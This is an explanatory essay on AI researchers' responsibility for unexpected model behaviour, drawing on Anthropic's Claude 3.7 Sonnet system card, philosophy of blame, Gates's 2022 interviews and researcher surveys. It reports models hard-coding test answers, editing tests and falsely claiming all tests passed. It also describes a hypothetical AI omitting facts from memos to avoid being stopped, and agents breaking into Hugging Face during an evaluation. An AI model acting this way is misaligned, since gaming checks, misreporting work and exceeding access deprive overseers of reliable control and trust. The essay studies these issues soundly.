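# Do AI researchers hold themselves responsible for systems that behave unexpectedly?

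## What it means to be responsible for a system that behaves unexpectedly

Moral philosophy, law and engineering ethics all address who has to prevent the harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system might cause, and who has to answer for harm that it has caused. Both questions are harder to settle when nobody intended the harm. Engineers train a modern AI model by letting a program adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. The trained model sometimes does things that its designers did not intend.

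### A coding model that altered its tests

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, documented an example of unexpected behavior in February 2025 in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the report issued alongside the model. Programmers check code with tests, which run it on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could work on programming tasks as an agent, writing code, running the tests and revising its work over many steps with little human direction. It usually tried general solutions first, but after repeated failures it sometimes wrote code that only returned the values needed to pass the tests, or edited the tests to match its faulty output.

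Anthropic traced this to "reward hacking" during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defines reward hacking as exploiting a flaw in that function, so that the model gets the reward without learning the behaviour its designers intended. For example, if the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, a program that contains a copy of the answers gets the same score as one that solves the problem.

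The behaviour was rare in ordinary use. To study it, Anthropic later built coding tasks that no program could complete without cheating, for instance because one of the tests contained a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked 78% of them, and 80% when instructed not to hard-code any test and to report an unreasonable task. Its successors, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both hacked 51% without that instruction, and 19% and 7% with it. *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes, gives rates for two 2026 models on impossible coding problems without the instruction: 45% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. Those figures are second-hand and the tasks may differ, but they suggest that the problem has shrunk but still exists.

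### Misalignment, misuse and ordinary bugs

The altered tests in Anthropic's example are a case of misalignment, because the system pursued something other than what its designers intended. They are not a case of misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system for a bad purpose, because the customers wanted working code. If a contractor had asked the model to fake the tests to deceive a client, the model would have done as asked, and the fault would lie with the contractor.

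An ordinary bug is a mistake in instructions that a person wrote. If a programmer types a minus sign for a plus, anyone who reads the line can find the error and correct it. No line of code instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to copy out the expected answers. The mistake was that the reward didn't measure what the designers wanted. The distinction is not sharp. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues note in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used "bug" in 1996 for errors of modelling and design as well as of coding, and a badly chosen reward is a design error. In practice, the difference is in how people find the flaw. Reading the training code may not reveal a badly chosen reward, so someone has to watch what the model does.

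There is also some evidence that a model that learns to exploit a flawed reward on one task can misbehave outside that task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* studied a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to hack programming tests during reinforcement learning. Its score on a measure of "tool deception" rose during training, while the score of a comparison model that had not learned to hack fell.

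### Duties, blame and liability

People use "responsible" in several senses. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent harm. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, or deserving blame, for harm that has already happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates both with a drowning swimmer. A bystander has a responsibility to attempt a rescue, and if she refuses, others may blame her. The two senses often go together, since people tend to blame someone who neglected a duty.

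Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to suffer punishment for it. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, note that a person can be liable without being at fault, or even responsible for an outcome she did nothing to cause. A familiar example is an employer who pays for an employee's mistake. Cooper and colleagues add that people may have to answer for a harm because they can afford to pay for it, or because they can explain what went wrong.

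Blame is more demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of it require that the person had some control over the outcome, knew or could reasonably have known what her action might lead to, and was free to act otherwise. The last condition seldom decides a case in a software company, where few people act under compulsion, although a junior engineer may face consequences for refusing. A person's role usually matters more. Ryan and colleagues use "role responsibility" for the tasks and duties that attach to a post. A tester who never tests the model has neglected a duty, while a receptionist who could have tried it out has not.

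What counts as knowing enough changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the case of a programmer who released an experimental worm, a program that copies itself, onto the internet. It multiplied much faster than he had expected. Worms were fairly new then, so if the result truly surprised him, it was unclear whether he had been negligent. Surprise would not be an acceptable excuse now. Cooper and colleagues similarly observe that as debugging tools improve, bugs that once looked inevitable come to look sloppy. But they also observe that machine learning makes it easier again to excuse errors. Because it is statistical and never perfectly accurate, developers can plausibly present some harmful errors as a feature of the method.

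### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines nobody meets the conditions for blame. He began with ordinary products, where the manufacturer specifies how a device behaves, and whoever operates it within that specification takes over control and, with it, responsibility. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

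According to Matthias, this rule fails for learning machines because neither party has enough control. Such a machine changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters in use. A neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI models, does not store what it has learned as a readable list of rules, so its maker can only examine it by testing. And a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its maker cannot remove them all without also removing the learning. His example is a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait, so it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, so it would have to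 live with a growing class of harms for which nobody can justly be blamed.

The main reply to Matthias is that he should have looked for blame in the decision to sell the lift. Nobody could foresee the executive's wait, but the manufacturer knew that it could not fully predict how the lift would behave, and selling it was an ordinary human decision. Matthias conceded part of this in a footnote, where he said that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it had not properly advertised their dangers. He called that a different point and added that there might have been no safe alternative to sell.

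For a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reply looks right. Matthias set statistical knowledge aside because a failure rate gives no guarantee against any single failure, but a failure rate is what a person needs when deciding whether to release a product. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also acquired its habit before release, during training that its developer ran and could monitor, whereas the lifts learned in the customer's building. Anthropic had an alternative already on sale, the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that the habit was particularly pronounced in the newer model by comparison. The reply doesn't settle how much known unpredictability makes a release wrong. Makers of aircraft or medical devices can point to established standards to show that they took due care, but Ryan and colleagues find little agreement on what the equivalent would be for machine learning.

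### The problem of many hands

Matthias's argument would apply even to a lone inventor, but AI systems are rarely the work of one person. Ryan and colleagues credit the term "problem of many hands" to Dennis Thompson, a political theorist who wrote in 1980 about the moral responsibility of public officials. The problem is that so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is difficult, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for the result.

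Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. The classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Any one person's actions might not have been fatal without the others'. Machine learning involves even more people. Cooper and colleagues describe how some people define the task and collect the data, others choose a type of model, others train many versions and select the best by some metric, and others monitor the chosen version in use. Many teams also start from a model that another company trained.

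The usual answer is that people may be responsible even when they are hard to identify. Many of those involved with the Therac-25 could have acted differently. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harm through such a sequence of actions a technical challenge that people can meet. A contributor to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) observed that inquiries and tribunals in many countries already divide legal, if not moral, responsibility for accidents with tangled causes.

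Floridi (2016) went further, proposing to assign responsibility to every agent in a network who causally contributed to the harm, regardless of intent. He borrowed partly from strict liability, the legal rule that makes a party pay without proof of fault. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine had already warned against spreading responsibility so widely: "If everyone and everything is responsible, nothing is." Floridi's rule is also hard to reconcile with blame, which normally requires that a person could have known better. It is more convincing as a way to divide the costs. According to Ryan and colleagues, Thompson's own remedy was to create additional oversight bodies and give conflicting responsibilities to different parties.

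### Five people and one altered test

Suppose a customer ships faulty software because Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the test that would have caught the fault. The model is a poor candidate for blame. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is a cause of the death, but it intended nothing. The system card does not attribute the work to individuals, so imagine one person did each job.

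| Person | Control | Knowledge | Duty from the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed the reward | Strong | Of the general hazard, not of this instance | Open to dispute |
| Trained the model | Partial | Available in the training records | Depends on what the company assigned |
| Tested it | Indirect: could warn or delay | Missed in user testing | Strong |
| Deployed it | Strong | Yes, before launch | Strong |
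| Used it | Weak over the model, strong over the code shipped | Little, without reading the code | Strong for a professional |

The deployer, the person who approved the release, meets every condition. Before launch, Anthropic had detected the pattern, studied it and introduced mitigations that it described as partial. The deployer is therefore answerable, but whether she also deserves blame depends on whether the release was reasonable. She has a fair defence, because the company disclosed the behaviour, reported that changes to training had significantly reduced it in typical use, and advised customers to monitor for unexpected changes to test files. A business that builds its own product on the model makes the same decision, and it has the system card to inform it.

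The user is in a weaker position than that advice implies. Anthropic also recommended instructions that ask the model for general solutions. But when it later tested a similar instruction on impossible tasks, this model did not improve, so a user could follow the advice and still receive hard-coded answers. She might not notice, either. In one transcript Anthropic published, the model wrote a special case for a faulty test despite the instruction, then announced that all tests had passed. A professional programmer should still read code before she ships it. But if she took all the blame, she would be what Ryan and colleagues call a "liability sink", a person who absorbs blame for outputs that she did not create and may not understand.

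User testing missed the behaviour because it appeared mostly after several failed attempts, in certain programming settings. Automated classifiers, which scan text for given patterns, found it in the training records. In early 2025 the tester could perhaps have claimed that the problem was new, as the worm's author could. That excuse is much weaker now, because Anthropic went on to write dedicated tests for reward hacking and ran them throughout the training of the Claude 4 models. The trainer had the most direct access to the evidence, but she might say that one colleague wrote the reward and that it was another's job to look for faults.

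The responsibility of the person who designed the reward is the hardest to judge. She had a good deal of control. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic made the reward signal more robust, fixed weaknesses in the training environments and increased its monitoring. In one of those environments, the rate of hacking was 54% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15% for Claude Opus 4 and 13% for Claude Sonnet 4. Several things changed at once, so the effect of the reward can't be isolated, but developers could apparently do a lot about the problem. Although she could not have predicted this particular altered test, she could have known that models exploit flawed rewards, because the field already had a name for it.

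Her duty is less clear. Two designers with the same control and knowledge may see it differently. One may think that doing her job well includes designing a reward that resists exploitation. The other may think that her job is to make the model better at programming, and that a safety team should catch the exploits. Philosophers can argue about which of them is right, but how many researchers hold each view and whether they act on it are empirical questions.

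## Ninety-seven machine learning researchers asked about alignment in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates (2022), a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates asked whether they expected advanced systems to do what their designers intended and, in about half the interviews, whether they would work on the problem themselves. The interviews record views from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of the researchers thought the systems under discussion were more than 50 years away. The conversations were long enough for the researchers to explain their answers, and several of their reasons concern whose job the problem is.

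### The sample and the questions

According to *Interviews*, the project's online archive, Gates selected 92 of the researchers at random from submissions in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes these five as generally more senior people whose opinions about safety seemed particularly useful.

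Researchers were selected at random to be invited, but most ignored the email, so the participants were not a random sample. Gates recalled that the response rate was usually below 5%, and thought this favoured friendly, sociable people who had time, liked talking about their work or wanted the payment. The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety, so people did not sign up out of an interest in that subject. Most participants were young academics. The average age was 31, and 38 participants were doctoral students. Eighty-seven were men.

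Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates described an imaginary "CEO AI" whose owner tells it to maximise profit without running out of money, exploiting people or causing side effects. Gates explained that people do not yet know how to turn such wishes into a mathematical objective that a system can pursue, and that this might remain difficult. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers ...", and that this is dangerous.

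That wording combines the claim that systems will fail to do what their designers intended with the claim that much harm will follow, and a researcher could accept the first but deny the second. It also concerns highly intelligent future systems, so a researcher who rejected it might still have worried about the systems of 2022.

Gates also asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off, and whether that was dangerous. In this example, the CEO AI needs human approval for its plans, which it requests in a one-page memo. It notices that people stop a plan when the memo contains certain facts, so it leaves those facts out.

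Gates belonged to the community of people concerned about alignment, and often argued back when a researcher raised an objection. This drew out more of the researchers' reasoning than a questionnaire would have, but it may also have pushed some of them towards agreement.

### How the researchers answered

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment question, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid. But 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 gave both answers within the same hour. More than half of the computer vision researchers never accepted the argument, while over 80% of those who worked on present-day safety and related subjects accepted it at some point.

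Some objections were about how much misalignment matters. Several researchers thought a system did not need to be perfectly aligned. Others pointed out that people are misaligned with one another and society copes. Gates replied that most people have far less power than a very advanced system might have, and that people resemble each other in biology and culture in ways that an artificial system need not. The reply is reasonable for the systems Gates had in mind, but the fifth or so of the sample who thought nobody would ever build them had little reason to find it persuasive.

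Most of the researchers, 76%, had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Some of those who knew the term could not have defined it.

These figures are approximate. One assistant did most of the labelling, and nobody systematically checked the labels. The shares also include the five recommended researchers, who had thought about alignment more than most.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and received 82 replies. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take some new action at work. Gates, who had made the case for concern, asked both as yes-or-no questions, so some researchers may have said yes out of politeness. Those who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than those who had not, so a lasting effect did not necessarily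 mean agreement.

### Who answered the question about joining in

Only 55 of the 97 researchers gave an answer about working on alignment. Thirteen of those were potentially interested, and three more were already doing it.

Gates tended not to raise the subject with people who thought advanced AI would never arrive or who rejected the arguments, because it would have frustrated them. Gates also raised it more often in later interviews. The 13 in 55 (24%) therefore comes from a more sympathetic group than the whole sample. If none of the 42 people who weren't asked would have been interested, the share falls to 13%. The true share for the sample is probably between the two, and the low response rate makes it risky to apply either figure to the profession.

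The wording also varied. Gates asked some people whether they had taken any action and others what would motivate them to start. Some researchers took the question to be about safety in general and replied that they already worked on it, meaning subjects such as privacy or robustness. At least five of the 35 people whose answers count as a "no" responded this way. They had turned down alignment research without rejecting all responsibility for how AI systems behave.

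Researchers who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to want to work on the problem as those who did not. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 68% of those who accepted the argument did not want to work on the problem, compared with 69% of those who did not accept it. The second group contained only 13 people, and Gates's choices about whom to ask could have hidden a real difference.

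Expressing interest did not predict what people did later. None of the 13 interested researchers reported a new action at work, and all 12 who reported one had either declined in the interview or given no clear answer. With so few people this could be chance, and the new action might have been something other than research, such as mentioning the subject to a colleague. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the 13 would act on their interest or that everyone else was indifferent.

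### Reasons for declining

Some researchers said that the problem was not theirs to address, because they had other priorities, interests or positions. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a transcript named after an anonymous code, a computational neuroscientist gave this reason but also expressed a sense of obligation. They had not heard of AI alignment but "completely" agreed with the argument. Asked what would cause them to work on long-term risks, they answered that their field was not really contributing to the problem. They also thought that people who understand these algorithms have "in some sense a duty to stand up to these types of problems". For the moment, though, they had their own "interests and priorities", and the matter was "something to get to eventually".

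There is a good case for this answer, because the neuroscientist did not train commercial models and could not have changed how anyone else trained them. They had very little of the control that blame requires, and their job gave them no duty to test other people's systems. The interviewer agreed that computational neuroscience was unlikely to contribute much, and made a similar admission: "am I working in technical AI safety? Nope."

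The neuroscientist's argument has a weakness, because it gives two different grounds for a duty. If the duty comes from contributing to the problem, the neuroscientist may have been free of it, although earlier in the interview they had hoped that their work was contributing in some sense to a more humanlike general artificial intelligence. But if understanding the algorithms is enough to create the duty, they already had it, as did nearly everyone else in the sample. Such a duty might require someone to speak up when a system looks unsafe, but not to change careers.

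Other researchers thought that their skills were better suited to other work, or that they were too far from the forefront to be a good fit. This differs from saying "not my problem", since people can consider a problem theirs and still be unable to help. A lack of fit is also easier to remedy. Almost all of the 13 potentially interested researchers said that they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. A doctoral student whose supervisor and funding determine the topic can't easily supply those things alone. This argument is weaker for senior researchers, who can choose their own questions and often their students'.

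Another group wanted to see examples of the risk in current systems. The neuroscientist, who was partly in this group, would have become more concerned with "huge evidence" that generally intelligent systems were close. Seven people said they would need to know what type of advanced AI was coming before they could work on making it safe. History partly supports this view. A comment on Gates's post of the first transcripts quoted another anonymous researcher, known as 7ujun, who said the algorithms people consider to be AI had "changed dramatically over the past 50 years". Gates was sympathetic and conceded that someone worrying about alignment in the 1950s could have made little progress without knowing about deep learning, the method behind today's systems.

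Examples of systems pursuing the wrong objective already existed in 2022, but they were easy to dismiss. Gates used one from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted a program to win the race but rewarded it for points, and it found a corner of the course where it could circle indefinitely, collecting points without finishing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the same pattern when it altered tests, but it did so in a commercial product that people used for paid work. A researcher who was waiting in 2022 for a current system to pursue the wrong objective has had an example since February 2025. The altered tests do not establish the separate claim about shutdown, which needs its own evidence.

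In the wider discussion of the two arguments, 17 people considered misuse a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, and Gates thought this had influenced some answers. Concerns about misuse or other risks could justify a researcher's decision to work on something else first, even if she believed everything Gates had told her.

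### Whether normal progress will solve alignment

One of the most common reasons researchers gave for rejecting the alignment argument was that people would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. If that is right, nobody needs to take on alignment as a separate duty. The answers grouped under this reason varied widely, however.

The best version of this argument starts from the fact that an AI system that ignores its designers' intentions is a bad product. A customer who pays for working code does not want a program that only appears to work, so a company that leaves the fault alone loses business. The company can also study a real system with a known fault, whereas a researcher working decades earlier has to guess what the system will be like. Engineers in other fields have made many products safer by correcting what went wrong in the previous version.

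The record since 2025 supports part of this, because an ordinary commercial developer found an alignment failure and greatly reduced it. When told not to cheat on impossible programming tasks, the Claude 4 models cheated far less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released only months earlier.

However, one reading of "the normal course" is that models become better aligned simply because they become more capable. The Claude models are evidence against this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a more capable programmer than the model before it but also more prone to special-casing tests, and its successors improved after deliberate fixes to their training.

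The phrase may instead mean that companies will pay people to do such repairs. This is far more plausible, but a prediction that somebody will make the effort is not a reason to think that alignment needs no special effort. A researcher at a company that trains models may be the person the prediction depends on.

Commercial pressure works best on faults that customers can see. A customer who believed Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrongly implied that its code was sound would not have known to complain. Progress also seems to have slowed after the first repairs. Without an instruction against cheating, the Claude 4 models still cheated on about half of the impossible tasks, and the second-hand figures for two models of 2026 are only somewhat lower. Those two models were much more capable than their predecessors, so if greater capability alone stopped models from cheating, the drop would probably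 have been larger.

Gates doubted in 2022 that companies had economic incentives to align systems perfectly with human values. Incentives have worked better than that might suggest, at least for faults that spoil a product. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* made a narrower complaint that has held up better: companies earn money from small performance gains over their competitors, and most conference papers report such gains without investigating how the system works. The neuroscientist expected people to study a system's workings seriously only once performance stopped improving. If the neuroscientist was right, alignment work does happen as part of normal progress but tends to come late.

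### Whether testing will catch failures

Some of the researchers expected people to test AI systems, find the problems and add safeguards before release. Most engineering works this way. Nobody expects an aircraft designer to foresee every fault before testing, and even if trained systems will have faults, testing may catch them before the systems reach the public. Testing also measures how often a system fails, which, according to the reply to Matthias, a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release it.

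Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a fair test of this idea because Anthropic's staff found the fault before launch. User testing missed it, and only automated scans of the training records detected it. Testing therefore catches a failure only if somebody decides to look in the right place. Anthropic later wrote dedicated tests for the fault, but these would have been much harder to design before anyone had noticed it.

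Catching the failure also did not keep it from reaching customers, because Anthropic released the model with the fault only partly fixed. That may well have been reasonable, but the researchers who relied on testing in 2022 were assuming that people would fix what the tests revealed or hold the product back. Either step requires someone with enough authority to act on the results, perhaps delaying the release.

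A deeper objection applies to systems that can affect their own tests, as in the memo in Gates's second question. If a system can predict which facts will make people stop it, their checks become less informative as the system becomes more capable. Gates thought this would prevent ordinary trial and error from working, because a misaligned system might resist correction and leave people with only one chance to get it right. In June 2022 Gates acknowledged that no existing system behaved this way, and attributed this to their poor reasoning.

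Models in 2025 showed a limited version of what Gates described. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited a test to match its faulty output, it interfered with the procedure meant to reveal the fault. A flawed reward was enough to cause this, without a plan to avoid shutdown or any general wish to deceive. People still discovered the edit because they had other records that the model had not altered. Testing can therefore catch such behaviour as long as the system does not control all the evidence. Tests can also cause damage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

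The researchers were right that testing would catch some failures before release, but that was a poor reason to treat alignment as somebody else's concern. Good tests require much of the same knowledge as alignment research. For example, detecting reward hacking requires understanding how a reward can go wrong.

### When everyone assumes that others are on top of it

Many of the researchers believed that society, governments or the leading AI companies already had rules and safety measures to deal with the problem, or would develop them in time.

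At its best, leaving alignment to others is ordinary division of labour. Surgeons leave the anaesthetic to an anaesthetist, and patients are safer for it. Alignment already had specialists in 2022. Gates listed safety teams at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, several independent organisations, and groups at universities including Berkeley and Cambridge. A computer vision researcher who left alignment to them might have been making good use of everyone's abilities.

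The belief can be reasonable for each person but still produce a bad result when everyone holds it. The volunteer's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, shows how. Suppose a task would benefit each of *n* people by an amount *b*, and any one of them could complete it alone by giving up a smaller amount *c*. Each would rather do the task than see it left undone, but would most like someone else to do it.

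Someone who does the task gains *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who waits gains *b*, unless all the others wait too, in which case she gains nothing. Suppose that everyone waits with the same probability *p*. Then all *n* − 1 others wait with probability *p*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and acting is exactly as attractive as waiting when

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *p*<sup>*n*−1</sup>), which gives *p*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *c*/*b*.

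At that point nobody has a reason to behave differently. The probability that nobody does the task is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, or (*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>. If the cost is half the benefit, that probability is 25% for a group of two, 46% for ten, and almost 50% for 97. Each extra person makes it a little more likely that nobody acts.

One volunteer can't complete alignment, unlike the task in this model, so a few people may start and the work may still fall short. But researchers, unlike the model's participants, can talk to each other, and an employer can assign and pay for the work, which removes the need for a volunteer. Leaving the job to others is safest when a particular person has accepted it and has the means to do it. It is riskier when researchers expect companies to act, companies expect regulators to set rules, and regulators expect researchers to tell them what the rules should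 be.

Some other answers suggest that the researchers were not very confident in these people. Of the 28 who discussed policy, 11 said that policymakers did not know enough about AI. Of the 41 who told Gates what they would like to change about their colleagues' attitudes, 18 wanted them to care more about ethics or safety. The researchers who gave these answers were not necessarily the ones who relied on others, so the answers do not show that anyone was inconsistent.

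Gates's own objection was that there were fewer specialists than people making AI more capable, and that the specialists' community was growing more slowly. A researcher who believes others are handling the problem can check by finding out who they are and whether they think there are enough of them. To do that, most of the people Gates interviewed in early 2022 would first have had to learn what AI alignment was.

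## What researchers say in surveys about responsibility and safety

Ninety-seven interviews cannot show how common an opinion is among the many thousands of people who publish AI research, but several teams have surveyed larger groups. They asked what worries researchers, how much weight safety deserves and who should answer for the effects of AI systems. Most respondents agree with general statements that safety matters and that developers are accountable, but far fewer name the behaviour of the systems themselves as their greatest worry.

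### The University College London survey

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 people by email to take part in what it believes is the largest survey of AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 of the responses. The team took the names from papers posted to an online archive between 2020 and early 2024, so the sample included theorists, scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Seventy-seven per cent worked in universities or research organisations.

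In the survey, two thirds of respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should have to answer for the systems' "real-world impacts". This surprised the team, because developers of a technology have often found it easy to pass responsibility for its effects on to the users.

The survey also included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 answers and gave each up to three labels from a list of 51. Ten of the labels concern who or what causes the harm.

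| Label | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by members of the public or criminals |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Overuse | 3.3% | Relying on AI too much, or where it is not needed |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% | Blind trust or carelessness |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
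| Performance | 4.0% | Made-up answers and other limits in accuracy and robustness |
| Black box | 3.8% | Not knowing how a model reaches its outputs |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |

Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned at least one of the four kinds of use at the top of the table. The six labels from alignment to safety, which all concern what a system does or how it works, together cover up to 18.8% of the answers. The true share is probably a little lower, because some answers had more than one label. Researchers therefore worried more about how people use AI than about the systems themselves. Comparing the four use labels with alignment and control alone (4.0%) would exaggerate the difference, making it about six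 times.

The labels also overlap in meaning. This survey's "misuse" includes honest mistakes, though the word usually implies intent. If a lawyer files a document that cites court cases a chatbot invented, one reader might call that incorrect use and another poor performance. Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She did most of the labelling, and noticed that few people who mentioned misuse explained what kind they meant. One answer under malicious use named "profit-hungry corporations", which could include the companies that make the systems as well as outsiders.

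### A division of moral labour

O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence in the survey of a "division of moral labour", in which researchers are responsible for the research itself and everyone else is responsible for how people use the results. The answers about use fit this reading, as does a finding in the team's first report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which roughly means in how people use AI rather than how researchers develop it. The report also found that researchers and the public gave different answers about who should make sure people use AI safely.

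There is a good case for this division. Someone who publishes a better method for recognising faces can't know whether a hospital or a secret police force will adopt it, but the police chief does know and can decide against it. Legislators can ban one use and permit another, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. A researcher who tried to prevent every harmful use would have to stop publishing or make political decisions that nobody elected her to make.

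However, the division doesn't excuse anyone from dealing with unexpected behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to alter tests came from its training, which is the researchers' responsibility under the division. A researcher who accepts it should therefore see preventing such faults as her profession's job, even if she leaves fraud and propaganda to the police.

People can change who seems responsible for a failure by describing it differently. If a programmer ships code because a model's output falsely stated that all tests had passed, the model's developer could either say that the system misled her or blame her for trusting it uncritically. This matters more for AI than for most products, because developers can nearly always say that users should have checked the output.

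It is also doubtful that most researchers believe in the division. The real-world impacts of AI include the effects of how people use it, so anyone who held strictly to the division should have rejected the statement about responsibility, but two thirds accepted it. The quarter who worried about use might all belong to the remaining third, or they might all have agreed with the statement. O’Donovan and colleagues compared the worries with gender, sector, optimism, belief in the inevitability of human-level AI and views about the public's understanding, but they did not report comparing them with the answers on responsibility, which would be a direct test.

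A researcher's worries are also a poor guide to what she regards as her duty. She may worry most about criminals using AI models and still think it is her job to make models that refuse to help them.

Other answers are also evidence against the division. Only a quarter of the respondents thought that companies should be allowed to train models on any publicly available text or images, so most did not regard data as mere raw material. In an earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked machine learning researchers about military work. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics, a distinction they would have no reason to draw if they left all uses to society. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own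 organisation decided to work on such weapons.

A weapon is an unusual case because its builders know what it is for. The answers suggest that researchers accept some responsibility for uses they can foresee and leave the uses of general-purpose methods to others. This view fits the usual conditions for blame, since a person who can foresee a use has the knowledge that blame requires.

The two-thirds figure shows that researchers think creators bear some responsibility, but not that two thirds of them accept a duty of their own. The statement concerns "the people who create AI systems", and most of the respondents were academics who may not have counted themselves among them. A majority also said that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. A professor could agree that creators should be responsible for their systems while thinking only of a few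 large companies. The statement also does not mention unexpected behaviour, or distinguish blame from liability or from a duty to prevent harm.

### AI as normal technology

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology". The phrase comes from a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI may change society greatly but gradually, and that people can keep control of it as they do of other tools. O'Donovan and colleagues contrast this view with seeing AI as a potential superintelligence, and say researchers worry mainly about how people deploy systems and the resulting harm.

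If AI is normal in this sense, a researcher has some reason not to spend her career on controlling a superintelligence, but she still has no reason to ignore faults in existing products. One UCL respondent thought people should understand AI in general terms, as they understand a washing machine or a car. The makers of washing machines and cars are responsible for defects, and nobody accepts "it is only a machine" as an excuse. Matthias argued that learning machines do not fit the ordinary rules of product responsibility because they are so unlike earlier products. The normal technology view weakens that argument, because the more these machines resemble earlier products, the less reason there is to suspend the rules.

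The evidence that researchers see AI as a normal technology is mixed. The low figure for existential risk supports this view, but 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, but people usually mean a system that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks, which would be hard to describe as a normal technology. Even among those who thought AGI inevitable, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

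Asking for "one thing" also hides any concern that comes second. A researcher who worried most about unemployment and almost as much about alignment would count only towards unemployment. The low figures for alignment therefore show that few researchers put it first, though the others may still have thought it important.

Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reported that 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks. Yet four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed.

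### Agreement that safety matters

Surveys that ask about safety find broad agreement that it deserves attention. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people about nine statements. He drew the statements from the main objections that a language model extracted from 42 of Gates's interviews, so his survey measures opinion on arguments like those Gates heard. Most respondents were academics, and about a tenth were safety researchers.

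Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Agreement was strongest among safety researchers, who averaged 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.95 for academics and 3.71 for people in industry. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

Field describes the 77% agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe as a consensus on "professional responsibility", which is too strong, because someone can be concerned without doing anything differently. The respondents were also much less worried than the 77% suggests. Forty-two per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% thought that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed both that researchers should be concerned about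 catastrophe and that AGI is too distant to worry about, since 77% and 42% add up to 119%.

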